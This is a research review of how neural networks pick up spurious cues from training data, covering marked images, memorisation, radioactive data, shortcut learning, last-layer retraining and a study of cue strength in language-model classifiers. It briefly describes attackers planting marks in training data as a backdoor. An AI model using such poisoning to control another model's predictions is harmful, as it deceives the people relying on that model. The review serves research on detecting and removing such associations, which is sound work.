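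They could not add a context such as autumn to a test photograph as they could add a square, so they compared networks instead. They took test photographs of other objects in the chosen context and counted how many each network assigned to the target class. Ten training images increased this number significantly in five of nine trials. At a significance threshold of 5 per cent, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 significant increases in nine trials. When the context was grass or dim light, 100 images produced a significant increase in every trial.

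These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could probably already recognise such scenes and only had to connect them with a label. The experiment also counts only changed labels, so the four trials with no significant effect at ten images may still have produced weaker associations.

### A single marked image

Yang and colleagues sometimes found an effect from one image, but their marks could cover the whole picture. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) tested a much smaller mark, a five-by-five-pixel letter near the top-left corner of one training image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. They were concerned with medical data, where a hospital that removes patients' names from its X-rays might miss one.

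Their comparison includes a control for the effect of covering part of the image. They add the letter to an image, add a patch of random pixels of the same size to another copy, and compare the network's outputs. If y is the label of the marked training image, their score is the average of

log P(y | image with letter) − log P(y | image with random patch)

over the training images with label y. A positive score means that the letter makes the label more likely than a random patch does.

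They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images, marking one at a time. For the highest-scoring MNIST image, the average probability of the label was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with random patches. For the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 image, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.66. Some images had negative scores, and retraining with a different random seed could turn an image's score from positive to negative. These results support the claim that a network can learn a mark from one image, but not that it usually does.

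Hartley and Tsaftaris also propose a score for investigators who have neither the training data nor the label of the marked image. The score is how much the letter changes the network's outputs on unrelated images, minus the change that random patches cause. The main averages they report include only marked images with positive scores, so those averages must be positive. The score also has no baseline from a network trained without the letter, so a network that reacts more strongly to any letter than to random pixels would get a positive score even if it had learned nothing from the marked image.

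Their examination of a network's internal activity is more direct. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, they found one unit in the last hidden layer that responded to the letter but not to random patches, and another that responded to both. Yang and colleagues also found, in a similar network, that the largest weights from the pixels under the mark grew as the number of marked images increased.

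### Which training images carry the association

Yang and colleagues chose the images to mark at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that the choice can matter a great deal. To estimate how hard each image was to learn, they trained a ResNet20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and measured how far its predictions were from the correct labels. They then trained new networks after drawing a vertical line through either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of one class, which is 2 per cent of the class and 0.2 per cent of the training set.

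To test for the association, they drew the line on test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network misclassified nearly all of them when the line had been on the hardest training images, but almost none when it had been on the easiest, even with a more prominent line. In the latter case, the network responded to the line early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the end. For groups of 100 images between these extremes, misclassifications increased faster than difficulty did.

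In the hard-image case, the line overrides the core feature almost completely, a much stronger effect than the square has in the two-digit example. The effect could still go unnoticed in ordinary testing if the line were as rare in the test data as in training.

Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in language. They removed all training examples with negation words from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, then added "never" to the end of 100 pairs labelled as contradictions, out of 191,504 training examples. They also added "never" to test pairs from the other two classes, and the table shows accuracy on whichever of those classes was lower.

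| Training examples with "never" | Accuracy on non-contradictions with "never" |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

They conclude that easy examples do not contribute to spurious correlations, but that claim is too strong given this table. The easiest examples lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, a substantial effect even though the hardest lowered it by 66.

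In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as male or female. Some of the men in the training set wore glasses, but none of the women did, and the networks often misclassified women with glasses. When the researchers removed the 10 per cent of pictures of men with glasses that were hardest to learn, accuracy on women with glasses improved greatly, without a significant loss of overall accuracy. Removing up to 97 per cent of the pictures of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement.

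It is less clear how rare the glasses were. The main text describes a training set in which 10 per cent of the men wear them, but the appendix lists 2,500 of 5,000. If the appendix describes the networks in the removal experiment, the cue was common, though the 75 hardest pictures were enough to maintain the association once the rest were removed.

Hartley and Tsaftaris found a weaker role for difficulty. They had proposed in an earlier version, *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), that a network would more readily memorise a mark on a hard image. They estimated difficulty by self-influence, the degree to which training on an image changes the network's prediction for that image. In the later version, self-influence correlated with their memorisation score on MNIST (0.43) but not on the other two collections. Adding the letter to the MNIST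 image with the lowest self-influence raised its self-influence from almost zero to above that of any unmarked image, so even an easy image can affect training strongly once it has a unique mark.

The two sets of results are compatible if easy images can slightly change a network's outputs but only hard ones can change many labels. Mulchandani and Kim mostly counted changed labels, whereas Hartley and Tsaftaris measured changes in probabilities. But the studies also differ in how many images they marked and how they measured difficulty, and no experiment here varies these one at a time.

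### Marks that reveal where training data came from

Attackers can plant marks as a backdoor that lets them control a model's predictions whenever the mark appears. The owner of a data set can also plant marks to find out later whether someone has trained a model on it. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) changed images in ways that people cannot see but that leave a statistical trace in a network trained on them. On ImageNet, they could detect the trace when only 1 per cent of the training images were changed. The p-value was below 0.0001, which means that a signal this strong would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the network had not used the marked data.

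The method worked with several types of network, and randomly altering the images during training did not prevent detection. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) contrasts it with techniques that poison a data set and harm a classifier's accuracy, but gives no figure for the method's effect on accuracy.

The idea also works for text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model, Llama-2-chat-7B, generated watermarked instructions and answers. The watermark favoured a quarter of the model's vocabulary, and that quarter changed as the model wrote. The experimenters then trained a second model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text, with the watermarked share ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. The watermark left detectable traces in the second model.

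These experiments show that networks can retain patterns that are unrelated to their task and that a person would not notice. The experiments are weaker evidence about accidental cues, because the experimenters designed the marks to leave a trace and knew what to look for.

### Attempts to prevent or remove the association

Yang and colleagues tested three changes to training. Weight decay penalises large weights, and input noise adds fresh random values to the training images. At suitable strengths, both lowered the spurious score and improved accuracy on marked images, with little loss on unmarked ones. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, helped only when it also reduced ordinary accuracy. None of the three prevented the association completely.

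Hartley and Tsaftaris tested other common methods of reducing overfitting, the learning of details that do not generalise. They tried dropout, which switches off random units during training; data augmentation, which alters the images; and batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activity. None prevented memorisation of the letter. On CIFAR-10, the average score rose from 0.018 without these methods to 0.38 with dropout, 0.13 with augmentation and 1.7 with batch normalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, they found no significant difference. The CIFAR-10 increases are hard to interpret because the averages exclude negative scores, and because a network that reacts more strongly to all changes could also score higher. Stopping training early did not help either, because memorisation began early.

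Deleting the marked images after training also doesn't reliably remove the cue. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned the strongest noise pattern and trained them without the marked images for another 70 epochs, the same length as the original training. They also tried a method that estimates how the weights would have differed without those images and adjusts the weights to match. Neither method changed the spurious scores much. If someone asks a company to delete their picture, a trace of it may therefore remain in the company's model unless the company trains a new one from scratch.

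Mulchandani and Kim removed hard examples before the final training run. When the cue was relatively weak, removing a small share of the hardest images in every class reduced the learned association between the cue and the class, even though the method did not identify which images contained the cue. This does not work for a strong cue, because the cue makes images easy to learn, so the hardest images are mostly those without it. For strong cues, they used labels showing which images contained the cue and removed the hardest of those images.

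On Waterbirds, the method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.8 to 90.9 per cent, but lowered average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, from 98.1 to 92.5 per cent. The background had been helping the network on typical pictures, so this association was not hidden. The method also needs labels for the cue, which developers typically do not have, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* points out.

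## Experiments in which the cue duplicates the true feature

When only three training images carry a mark, the network still has to classify all the others without it. In other experiments, the cue accompanies the label throughout the training set. If every training triangle is red and every training circle is blue, a network can learn shape, colour or both, and any of these rules will classify test images correctly if they have the same pairing. To find out which features the network learned, experimenters then test it on images that break the pairing, such as blue triangles.

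In the strict form of this design, the cue and the true feature agree on every training example. In looser forms they disagree on a few, and a network can classify these conflict examples correctly only by learning the true feature or by memorising each example. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from whether the training set contains conflict examples.

### Colour, shape and texture

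Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Every combination has 100 versions, so an experimenter can control how often any two features agree by choosing which images to include. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional networks, to classify the images by one of the features.

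After training, they froze each network and trained a linear probe to read shape, texture or colour from the activity in its upper layers. Each feature had seven values, so guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. They also applied the probe to untrained networks, whose weights were still random. The probe read all three features better than chance, because random weights do not destroy the information in an image. It was most accurate for colour, then shape, then texture, and it read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

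Hermann and Lampinen call a feature enhanced if the probe decodes it more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one, and suppressed if the probe decodes it less accurately. When only one feature predicted the label, training enhanced that feature and partly suppressed the other two, which the probe still decoded better than chance.

They then made two features match on every image, so that both predicted every label. After training, the probe always decoded one feature much better than the other. When colour matched shape, it decoded colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape considerably less well. When shape matched texture, it decoded shape better. The results for ResNet-50 followed the same pattern. In each pair, the same feature was also easier to decode before training, so probing an untrained network may help predict which feature will be easier to decode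 later, without training it.

A linear probe sometimes decoded the less favoured feature less accurately after training than before. This happened to shape in two AlexNet layers when shape matched colour, and to texture in one layer when texture matched shape. A network can therefore lose information about a feature even when that feature predicts the label perfectly. However, the probe results do not show which feature determined the network's answers.

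Hermann and Lampinen also tested the more usual case, in which the core feature always gives the label and the cue only sometimes agrees with it. The probability of agreement ranged from 0.1, which means no correlation in this task, to 0.9. In AlexNet, training left the cue unchanged or suppressed it at levels below 0.9, and by about the same amount at each, so a colour that agreed with the shape half the time was represented no more clearly than an irrelevant one. At 0.9, training slightly enhanced the cue.

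This is evidence against the idea that networks learn every correlation in their training data. But the measure can miss a learned association, because a network may link a property to a label without making the property easier to decode. In the extreme case of colour, the probe could already decode the property perfectly from one layer of the untrained AlexNet, so training could not make it easier to decode there.

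### Ease of learning against reliability

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network will favour an easy feature over a more reliable hard one, using 32-digit strings of ones and zeros. The first 16 digits carried the easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract. The other 16 carried the hard feature, which was based on exclusive-or, a rule that depends on combinations of digits and that a single layer cannot compute. The hard feature matched the label on 90 per cent of examples. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50 per cent (chance) to 100 per cent.

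When the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, a small network trained on 256 strings relied on it more than on the hard one. This preference lowers accuracy. If the two features err independently, the best rule is to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree, which gives 90 per cent accuracy overall. Following the easy feature instead gives 80 per cent.

The probe could read the easy feature even when that feature did not predict the label at all. It could read the hard feature reliably only when tests of the output showed that the network was using it, and a nonlinear probe did little better. Finding a hard feature in a network's activity is therefore much better evidence of learning than finding an easy one, which is poor evidence, because a network is unlikely to compute a hard feature by accident.

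Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, called the two influences predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network extracts the feature from the input, regardless of how predictive it is.

In their synthetic task, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, a core value z_c and a cue value z_s. Each value follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of yμ, so its sign usually matches the label, and a larger μ makes the feature more predictive. The network receives neither value directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

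x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions of length 1, and α_c and α_s control availability. Making α_s 64 times as large as α_c makes the cue dominate the input. It adds no information about the label, because an ideal classifier could simply divide by 64.

When the core feature is imperfect, even an ideal classifier makes some use of the cue. Hermann and colleagues therefore scored each classifier's reliance from −1, if it follows only the core feature, to +1, if it follows only the cue, and defined

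shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

Some of the experiments used a core feature with 90 per cent predictivity, a cue with 85 per cent predictivity, and a correlation of 0.6 between the two within each class. For these settings, the formula for normal distributions gives the accuracy of classifiers that put different weights on the cue.

| Weight on the cue, relative to the core feature | Accuracy |
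|---|---|
| 0 (core feature only) | 90.0% |
| 0.4 (ideal) | 90.7% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 90.2% |
| Cue only | 85.0% |

A classifier that weights both features equally relies on the cue two and a half times as much as it should, yet loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Random differences between training runs could easily hide a loss this small.

The networks showed this excess. When the two features were equally predictive, they relied more on the more available one. When the cue was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Passing the core feature through additional random layers, which made it harder to recover, also increased the bias.

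### Why some visual cues win

Hermann and colleagues turned the synthetic task into pictures of a circle and a square, with the cue in the circle's colour and the core feature in the square's. They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on these pictures. When the two features were equally predictive, enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

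They also tested photographs sampled from Waterbirds, in which the bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, ResNet18's accuracy rose steeply on pictures where the bird and background agreed and fell steeply on pictures where they conflicted. Its accuracy changed far more than that of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which weights each feature according to how well it predicts the label. The same happened with CelebA faces labelled as attractive or not, where the cue was a smile.

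Even an ideal classifier can have a hidden association in this task. Suppose the bird alone gives odds of 99 to 1 for its label, and the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the bird. The odds for the bird's label are then 99 × 19 on a congruent picture, a probability of 0.999, and 99 ÷ 19 on a conflict picture, a probability of 0.839. The ideal classifier is less confident on the conflict picture but still follows the bird. ResNet18 often changed its answer on such pictures, so it relied on the background much more than the statistics justify.

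That excess does not by itself show what makes a background available, because learning to recognise birds from about 1,200 photographs is hard whatever the background looks like. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered the pictures while keeping the background equally predictive. Accuracy on conflict pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird. These results are good evidence that how easily a network can extract a cue affects how much it uses that cue.

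The results do not support a fixed ranking of visual cues. In Trifeature, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, whereas several studies that Hermann and colleagues cite found that networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. Kim and colleagues found faults in the standard cue-conflict images, which weakens some of the ImageNet evidence, but the order may also depend on how the images present each cue. Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks often favour textures and backgrounds because they cover so much of an image. They cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks classified by shape more often as the background texture became fainter.

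However, size cannot be the only factor. Hermann and colleagues also cite a study by Malhotra and colleagues in which networks classified pictures by individual pixels that predicted the class, instead of by the objects in the pictures. A single pixel covers almost none of the image, but a network can detect it without combining information from different places.

### When the training set contains a few exceptions

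In the strict form of Trifeature, a network that had learned colour made no errors that learning shape could correct. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied training sets in which a small share of the examples contradicts the cue.

The inputs are lists of numbers, each +1 or −1. In one of the main tasks, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers, and the cue is the product of four others. Such a product, called a parity, is hard to learn because changing any one number reverses it, so no smaller group of the numbers predicts it at all. Parities with more terms are harder to learn. The label always equals the core feature. The cue agrees with the label with probability λ, so λ = 0.5 means no correlation, and λ = 0.99 means the cue conflicts with the label in one example in every hundred.

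This task lets researchers vary a feature's difficulty precisely. In 2020, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight segments needed to separate two classes, and observed that networks may prefer simple features to more reliable complex ones. Qiu and colleagues instead define a feature's complexity by how training proceeds and how long it takes.

Their main networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and received new examples at every step, so they could not memorise the exceptions. When λ was below about 0.8, the correlation had little effect on how long the networks took to learn the core feature. Above that, the time increased sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, but a cue almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning.

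Real training sets are limited, and with limited data the delay in learning the core feature can become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of tens of thousands of examples, many networks on the parity task never learned the core feature well. The result at λ = 0.99 therefore shows that one exception in a hundred can be enough for a network to learn the core feature, but only with unlimited data.

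#### Separate units for the cue and the core feature

Qiu and colleagues followed the weights of individual units during training. Some units developed large weights on the four cue numbers early and kept them. Other units, which had not responded to the cue at the start, gradually developed large weights on the ten core numbers. A network with more layers showed a similar division in its hidden layers.

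Their evidence from photographs is weaker. They fitted one new last layer to predict the bird in Waterbirds and another to predict the background, then listed the units to which each gave a large weight. There were 135 units for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 on both lists. This small overlap is weak evidence of a division between bird and background units, because chance would produce about the same number. The original last layer gave appreciable weight to 1,622 units, and two random selections of 135 and 72 from these would share 135 × 72 ÷ 1,622, or about 6. For CelebA, the two lists had 149 and 134 units and shared 12, while chance would produce about 14.

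#### The cue remains after the core feature is learned

When λ was high, the networks kept the cue after they had learned the core feature. A newly fitted last layer could still recover the cue, and the original last layer kept its weights on the units that carried it, even with a penalty on large weights. When λ was around 0.6, the cue faded as the networks learned the core feature.

In one comparison on the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for units that carried the core feature and 0.97 for units that carried the cue, so the cue's units were still connected to the output. These weights do not measure the cue's effect on the log-odds, which also depends on how strongly the units respond. But a network that keeps such connections while classifying even conflict examples correctly has the structure of a hidden association. Among experiments with duplicate features, this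 is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden association.

In another task, the network learned the cue and the core feature at the same time instead of learning the cue first. Both features were staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on) and test whether the total is at least zero. Learning a short product helps a network learn the next one.

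This is a problem for methods that stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as conflict examples. Qiu and colleagues tested such methods on a difficult staircase task and on pictures that combined a cat or dog with a truck or car. They divided the number of conflict examples a method correctly identified by the number of examples that either were conflict examples or were identified as such. This ratio, which is 1 for a perfect method, stayed below 0.5.

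### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the activity of the units below it into a score for each label. If those units carry the core feature but the last layer gives the cue too much weight, replacing only the last layer should correct many of the errors. Researchers test this by freezing the rest of the network and fitting a new last layer to data in which the cue does not predict the label. Qiu and colleagues credit Kirichenko, Izmailov and co-workers with showing that this is enough to match the best methods on many standard data sets.

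Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, applied the method to Waterbirds and to ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. In their ISIC training set, 47 per cent of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones appeared with a coloured calibration patch. For testing, they added patches to pictures of malignant lesions. They used ResNet18 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and combines information from all of them at once. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of label and cue.

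| Network | Data | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ISIC | 37% | 71% |
| ResNet18 | Waterbirds | 46% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% | 76% |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% | 86% |

The units below the last layer therefore carried much more information about lesions and birds than one could tell from the original answers. On ISIC, the improvement came with a drop in ResNet18's average accuracy from 85 to 79 per cent.

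These results do not establish that the networks learned the core feature from the biased pictures, because Le and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which could probably already distinguish many kinds of bird. Qiu and colleagues note that the core feature is often very easy to decode from pretrained networks before any further training, and that networks with random initial weights fail to learn it on Waterbirds. The parity experiments avoid this problem because their networks started from random weights.

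Retraining the last layer improved the parity networks by nearly disconnecting the cue. Qiu and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and fitted a new last layer to balanced data. The average weight on the cue's units fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the weight on the core units fell only from 1.53 to 0.57. Even refitting the last layer on the original, unbalanced data reduced the weight on the cue's units to 0.16.

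### Units that respond to the cue in real images

Le and colleagues examined individual units to find out whether networks trained on photographs separate the cue from the core feature as clearly. They used Grad-CAM to make a map of the image regions that most affected each unit in the layer below the last, and kept only the strongest regions. Their neuron spurious score is the share of those regions that lies on the cue, averaged over images:

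s = average of (highlighted area on the cue ÷ total highlighted area).

Le and colleagues calculated it from 50 training images. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the spurious score of Yang and colleagues, which measures changes in a network's output.

In the ResNet18 trained on the skin lesions, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units scoring above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and most units scoring below 0.2 highlighted the lesion. Units in between highlighted the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others.

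Disconnecting the units with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37 to only 40 per cent. Fine-tuning the last layer on balanced data raised it to 51 per cent, and doing both raised it to 56 per cent. Most of the patch's influence must therefore have passed through other units.

Full retraining of the last layer raised the figure to 71 per cent and removed 80 per cent of the last-layer weights, but the average neuron score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how the network combines its units without truly eliminating the cue. This is reasonable as a conclusion about the units, since the method doesn't change them, but the patch may now affect the answers less. The score measures where a unit responds, not the size or sign of its weight in the last layer, so two units that respond to the patch could cancel each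 other out.

The vision transformer had few units that clearly specialised in the cue. Its average scores were 0.23 on the skin lesions and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and its maps were more spread out. A transformer relates the parts of an image through components called attention heads. In one layer, 4 of the 12 heads strongly connected part of the lesion with the calibration patch. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the network encodes the lesion and the patch together. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not test whether changing those heads would alter the output.

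In a more direct intervention, they froze ResNet18's weights and learned which 80 per cent to keep, using training data that excluded benign lesions with patches. The smaller network was about equally accurate with and without a patch, so removing the other weights had eliminated most of the patch's effect. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to about 49 per cent, apparently because some of the weights that encoded the patch had also helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

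### Why some studies find a feature suppressed and others find both retained

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks suppress one of two duplicate features, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that networks retain both. The studies examined different features under different conditions, so their findings conflict less than they appear to.

| Experiment | Agreement between the features in training | Harder feature | Easier feature |
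|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, colour and shape (Hermann and Lampinen) | 100% | Shape less readable than before training in some layers | Colour almost perfectly readable |
| Parity task (Qiu and colleagues) | 99% | Learned perfectly, but slowly | Retained |
| Parity task (Qiu and colleagues) | About 60% | Learned | Fades |
| Waterbirds, ResNet18 (Le and colleagues) | 100% | Bird still affects some answers | Background determines most answers |

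In Trifeature, shape was the harder feature and was suppressed, because learning it would not have reduced training errors once the network had learned colour. In the parity task, the network retained the easier feature but also had to learn the harder one to get the exceptions right. Both results are consistent with a network that learns the easy feature first and adds the hard one only if errors remain. The staircase experiments show that the order is not always so clear.

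The two studies also use different standards. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature suppressed if it is less readable than in an untrained network, even if a probe still reads it far better than chance. Qiu and colleagues call a feature retained if a new last layer can still recover it late in training. The same feature could therefore be suppressed by the first standard and retained by the second. How readable a feature is before training also matters. Colour is easy to read from a network with random weights, so training can hardly make it more readable, whereas a product of four numbers should be very hard to read at first, so training can hardly make it less readable.

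The strengths of correlation are not directly comparable either. No correlation means an agreement of 0.1 in Trifeature but 0.5 in the parity task. If p is the agreement and p₀ is its value when there is no correlation, then

(p − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement of 0.9 at which Trifeature cues were slightly enhanced becomes 0.89. In the parity task, the cue faded at 0.2 and persisted at 0.8 and above. Both studies thus find that strongly correlated cues leave more of a trace than weakly correlated ones. They may still differ at around 0.8, where Trifeature cues were not yet enhanced, but the tasks and measures differ too much to tell.

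The amount of data may explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks neglected the exclusive-or rule even though it was more reliable than the easy rule. Those networks had 256 examples, and the exclusive-or rule was wrong on a tenth of them, whereas Qiu and colleagues' networks had unlimited examples and a core feature that was never wrong.

Pretraining can preserve a harder feature even when the cue matches the true feature in every training example. Le and colleagues took pretrained ResNet18 networks and trained them further on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how many pictures had a background that conflicted with the bird. They then tested the networks on the same birds against both land and water backgrounds.

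| Conflict pictures in each training class | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

With no conflict pictures, the background duplicated the label perfectly, and the networks usually followed it, but the birds still had a substantial influence. The networks correctly classified 34 per cent of landbirds on water and 22 per cent of waterbirds on land. If they had used only the background, and recognised it as well as the congruent results imply, those figures would have been about 6 and 1 per cent.

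## Experiments on language models

In text, too, two features can predict the correct label equally well. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained classifiers to tell computer code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When the researchers tested them on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, the classifiers sorted passages by language.

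### Rating the strength of a feature

The researchers built most of their classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using two main methods. One was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole model on new data, here until it answered "X" for one class and "Y" for the other. The other was a probe of the model's internal activity, averaged over the passage.

An average of log-odds measures which feature a classifier follows. Suppose a classifier is fine-tuned to label Spanish code X and English prose Y. If it then gives Spanish prose log-odds of 7 in favour of X and English code log-odds of 5 in favour of Y, both answers match the language of the passage. The feature difference between language and code is the average, 6. It would be negative if the classifier had followed code instead.

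The researchers then gave every feature a single number, its feature strength, chosen so that

feature difference between A and B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The table shows three invented contests between language, code and formality, with fitted strengths of 8, 3 and 0.

| Contest | Measured difference | Difference predicted from strengths |
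|---|---|---|
| Language against code | 6 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Code against formality | 4 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Language against formality | 7 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

No three strengths can match all the measurements, since 6 and 4 do not add up to 7, but these give the smallest total squared error. Adding the same constant to every strength would not change the differences between them. If a fourth feature, lying, lost to formality by 2, its strength would be −2 and language should beat it by 10, which an experimenter could check by running that contest.

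The study covered 37 features, including writing style, false claims and planted strings of random characters. These formed 663 usable pairs, and the researchers trained on both pairings of each (for example, Spanish code against English prose, and English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. To test the strength ratings, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the ratings to the others and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were right for 92.4 per cent of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with probes, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

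A feature may still affect the classifier when a stronger feature determines the answer. A feature difference of 6 could come from a classifier that ignores code, or from one where language adds 10 and code subtracts 4. The researchers' simplified account of probes implies the second case. It assumes that each feature shifts the model's average activity by a fixed vector, a for the stronger feature and b for the weaker, and that the probe learns the direction a + b. If the vectors are at right angles, the probe's score is (|a|² + |b|²)/2 on a congruent passage and (|a|² − |b|²)/2 on a conflict passage. With |a|² = 16 and |b|² = 9, these scores are 12.5 and 3.5, whereas a probe that used only the stronger feature would score 8 on both. The weaker feature therefore changes the score without changing the answer, as in a hidden association.

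However, the study did not test for this directly. It also did not compare ordinary accuracy with and without the second feature.

### Which textual cues win

The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, both of which affect the whole passage. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it) and a writer's references to being an AI. In one contest, the training set paired emotional language with false claims and neutral language with true ones. The classifier then labelled a neutral passage about ocean tides "not emotional", with log-odds of 5.6, even though every sentence in it was false, including one about an emperor installing clockwork engines under the Atlantic in 1812.

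For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the model's average activity. This resembles availability in vision networks, which tend to rely on larger and more widespread cues. But in fine-tuning, short planted marks, such as a random string, were much stronger than expected from their effect on average activity. The researchers think fine-tuned models may be able to pick out a local mark that averaging dilutes. In support of this, a feature's strength in fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its effect on activity at the final position, where the model is about to answer, and 0.63 with its effect averaged over the passage.

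The features ranked in a similar order in other models. Probe rankings from four of these models had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ranking, and fine-tuning rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. In a larger model with 27 billion weights, the harmful advice feature became considerably stronger under fine-tuning, while the lying and sycophancy features improved less.

A single number per feature cannot explain every result. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. Fine-tuning also failed in about 40 per cent of runs in which two features were about equally strong, with the model giving the same answer to nearly every passage.

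#### Steering a model towards the intended feature

Naming the intended feature in the instructions moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature in the large majority of cases, although it moved the model away from some of the strongest features. For example, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Probes hardly changed, even though the underlying model had read the same instruction before the passage. The instruction apparently changed how the model answered more than how it represented the text.

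Making the weaker feature more extreme also shifted the result more for fine-tuned models than for probes, by an average of 3.7 in log-odds compared with about 0.2. The feature that the probe favored changed in only one of the 663 pairs.

A third approach is to add counterexamples, such as English code labelled as code. The researchers found that the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set. This fits an older finding by Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, that pretrained models such as BERT resisted spurious cues by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When these were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

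In the Redwood study, even plentiful counterexamples did not always teach the classifier to follow the intended feature. The researchers added the whole set of passages in which the stronger feature indicated the wrong label, then tested the classifier on the one combination of features it had not seen. It followed the intended feature in 69 per cent of pairs, but failed systematically when the gap in strength between the two features exceeded about 12.7. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

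#### Reliability

The study's author has serious doubts about its reliability. An automated AI research system carried out much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80 per cent chance of being right. The biggest concern is the passages, most of which one language model wrote and another checked.

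That concern remains despite the high prediction rates. If the first model consistently wrote obvious emotion but subtle lies, lying would lose most contests and the ratings would still predict the results well. The tests with more extreme features make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since a passage full of absurd claims could still lose. But the exact ranking of features needs independent replication with human-written text.

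### Sentence structure as a cue for the subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the grammatical pattern of a sentence as a cue. They use the term "syntactic template" for a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions often have this template, a model might learn to give a geographical answer to any question that has it. In their opening example, a model correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France", but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

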